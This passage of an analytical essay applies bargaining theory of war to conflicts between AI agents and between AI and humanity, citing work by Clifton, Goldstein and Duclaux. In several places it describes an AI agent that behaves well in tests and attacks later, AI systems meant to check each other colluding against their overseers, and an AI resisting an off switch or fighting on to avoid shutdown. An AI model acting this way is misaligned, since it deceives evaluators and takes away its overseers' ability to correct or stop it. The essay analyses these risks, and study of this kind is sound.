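Agents will often know only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the programs can't sustain peace in this game. Testing a rival's behaviour can run into the same problem, because an agent that can tell a test from the real situation can behave well in every test and attack later.

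They also simulated eight programs that received imperfect signals about which opponent they faced. In one set of simulations, programs attacked unless they were at least 80 per cent confident that the opponent was one they should cooperate with. When the signals removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, the programs attacked each other in every equilibrium. At 48 per cent, a peaceful equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Progress towards transparency might therefore bring no benefit until it passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between these toy programs and large neural networks.

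### Why verification may fail

A rival could have a complete copy of a neural network and still be unable to work out what it would do. Even the companies that build these networks have trouble working this out. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team studying the inner workings of the company's models had shifted away from trying to explain them fully. The team was concerned that more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch by reading what they write. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from a similar aim a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques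 could become less effective as AI develops.

This evidence comes from developers and testers, who often have good access to the AI systems they study. A rival would probably have less access, and the system it was studying would have reasons to mislead it. But future AI systems may be much better than people at understanding each other, so the limits of today's tools don't show that verification is impossible.

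Clifton expects the greatest danger early on, when AI agents may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or build trustworthy successors. An agent that stops to make itself more transparent could also fall behind its rivals. Even very advanced agents may be able to learn how willing another agent is to fight only by running simulations of it that take a lot of computing power.

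Being better able to make commitments can also increase conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats, which make extortion easier. Some commitments may be credible only if humans can't intervene, which would give people a reason to hand decisions over to AI. In the example of incompatible demands, the two agents would have been safer if neither could bind itself in advance.

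### Agents that don't fit the assumptions

AI agents may not have the consistent goals that the bargaining model assumes. A small change of wording can reverse what a language model chooses in a conflict game. Because language models learn from human writing, a future agent could inherit human biases. It could also pursue different goals in different settings. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a separate skill from intelligence, so agents won't necessarily acquire it as they become more capable.

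Training could also produce agents that want to harm others. Clifton gives the example of training that selects agents for beating their opponents rather than for their own scores. An agent can then gain by giving up some of its own score to lower someone else's. In the first territorial example, suppose each side counts every unit the other receives as a loss of half a unit to itself. A would then need at least 0.58 of the territory, and B would concede at most 0.67. The bargaining range would be a third as wide, so a much smaller power shift or disagreement about who would win could rule out a deal. If each side cared as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, there would be no deal that both preferred to war.

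It may also be unclear who the parties are. A thousand copies of one model might act as one agent, or they might develop different aims after working on different tasks. If one copy signs a treaty, its rival needs to know whether the other copies will keep it. Defining conflict as waste also causes a problem, because an inefficient trade then counts as conflict just as a catastrophe does. Clifton accepts that this is arguably a limitation of his approach.

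### Conflict between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI, rather than between AI systems. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely in this case. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal. The AI side could be a single agent, a swarm of copies or a government made up of different systems. He assumes that it has roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

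He thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people. He also expects many humans to be overconfident because they don't take AI seriously as an opponent.

These are good reasons to expect large errors, but such errors cause war only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than the combined harm they would suffer from fighting, measured as a share of the stakes. If war would do each side harm equal to 0.4 of the stakes, a gap of 0.7 would still leave room for a deal. Goldstein's argument is therefore stronger if at least one side expects war to do it little harm, for example because the AI system has backup copies in many countries.

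His argument about power shifts is more convincing. AI systems may improve quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may speed up their own development. Speed matters because Powell's condition for war compares how much the rising side's fighting power grows in one period with the surplus available for bargaining. If the surplus is 0.3 in every period, a rise of 0.5 in a single period rules out a deal, but the same rise spread evenly over five periods does not, because each period's rise is only 0.1.

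Settling some of the most important issues would also shift power. An AI system that agreed to an off switch, or gave up the right to improve itself, would be weaker in the next negotiation. Rebels face the same difficulty when a government asks them to disarm. In a conflict between humans and AI systems, humanity would usually be the declining side, so according to the theory of preventive war it would have reason to attack first.

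Goldstein's other concern is that the two sides may be unable to limit a war once it starts. Human enemies sometimes spare cities or avoid certain weapons because each side can see an obvious line and expects the other to respect it. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In his example, two sides that both fight a limited war get 0.4 each, and two that both fight a total war get 0.1 each. If only one limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from limiting itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Neither side would gain by breaking the limits while the other kept them, so this is closer to what Clifton calls miscoordination than to a commitment problem, which is Goldstein's term for it. The two sides might solve it by agreeing on limits beforehand.

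A commenter on a forum post introducing Goldstein's paper doubted that there would be a unified AI side and a unified human side. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. That would be enough to start a war, but it might not be enough to reach a peace agreement. Research on civil wars finds that divided movements are harder to bargain with, and an AI system's human opponents would be divided too. Goldstein's remedies therefore conflict, because making AI systems diverse, which he suggests so that they find it harder to act together, could also make it harder for them to negotiate a deal and keep it.

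Another reader objected that powerful AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival, with nothing to negotiate with. Goldstein himself excludes systems vastly stronger than humanity. The bargaining model technically still applies to such systems, but a peaceful deal could leave humanity with very little. If an AI system were certain to win a war and would lose only a thousandth of the stakes by fighting, humanity could keep at most a thousandth in a peaceful deal.

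The most promising ways for AI agents to keep peace with each other may do little for people, who can't open their own minds to inspection or rewrite themselves to honour a treaty. Duclaux and colleagues even treat cooperation between AI systems as a danger, because systems meant to check each other's work could collude against their overseers.

Governments might also fight each other over AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use powerful AI to dominate them, and concludes that reassuring them would be hard if they were very confident that it would do so. Humans would still be making the decisions in such a conflict, so the evidence from past wars would apply fairly directly.

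### Which human findings might carry over

Whether a finding about human conflict applies to AI agents depends on what produced it.

| Human finding | Condition behind it | Would AI agents share the condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peace agreements fail when nobody can guarantee them | No enforcer | Yes, unless they can bind themselves or an outsider can enforce deals |
| Large power shifts come before the longest and bloodiest wars | Strength changes faster than deals can allow for | Probably, and the shifts may be faster |
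| Strong states sometimes conceal their strength | Strength depends on surprise | Often, for example in cyberattacks |
| Offering people money for sacred goods can make them angry | Human emotion and group identity | Unclear, although they might imitate it |
| Subordinates tell rulers what they want to hear | Organizational politics | Not within a single agent, but possibly within a team |
| Leaders fight on when defeat would ruin them | The leader's personal fate | Possibly, if losing means shutdown |

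The first three conditions are features of the situation, so they could affect any agents in it. Cyberattacks are a clear example of strength that depends on surprise, because a secret flaw in a rival's software stops being useful once the rival learns of it and fixes it. The other conditions depend on how human minds and institutions work, so researchers would have to check whether AI systems have anything similar.

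Even if a condition affects conflict between AI systems in the same direction as it affects human wars, the size of the effect may differ. Power shifts might make conflict between AI agents more likely, as they seem to for states, but we can't infer how much more likely from Weisiger's estimates of how much power shifts prolong wars.

Agents that fit the model better wouldn't necessarily fight less. In Quek's experiment, the theory predicted no wars in games with enforcement and war in every game without it. The students fought in 17 per cent of games with enforcement and 63 per cent of games without it. Perfectly rational players would therefore have fought less than the students when there was enforcement, but more when there wasn't. Across a mix of both kinds of game, they would fight less than the students overall only if fewer than about 31 per cent of the games lacked enforcement.
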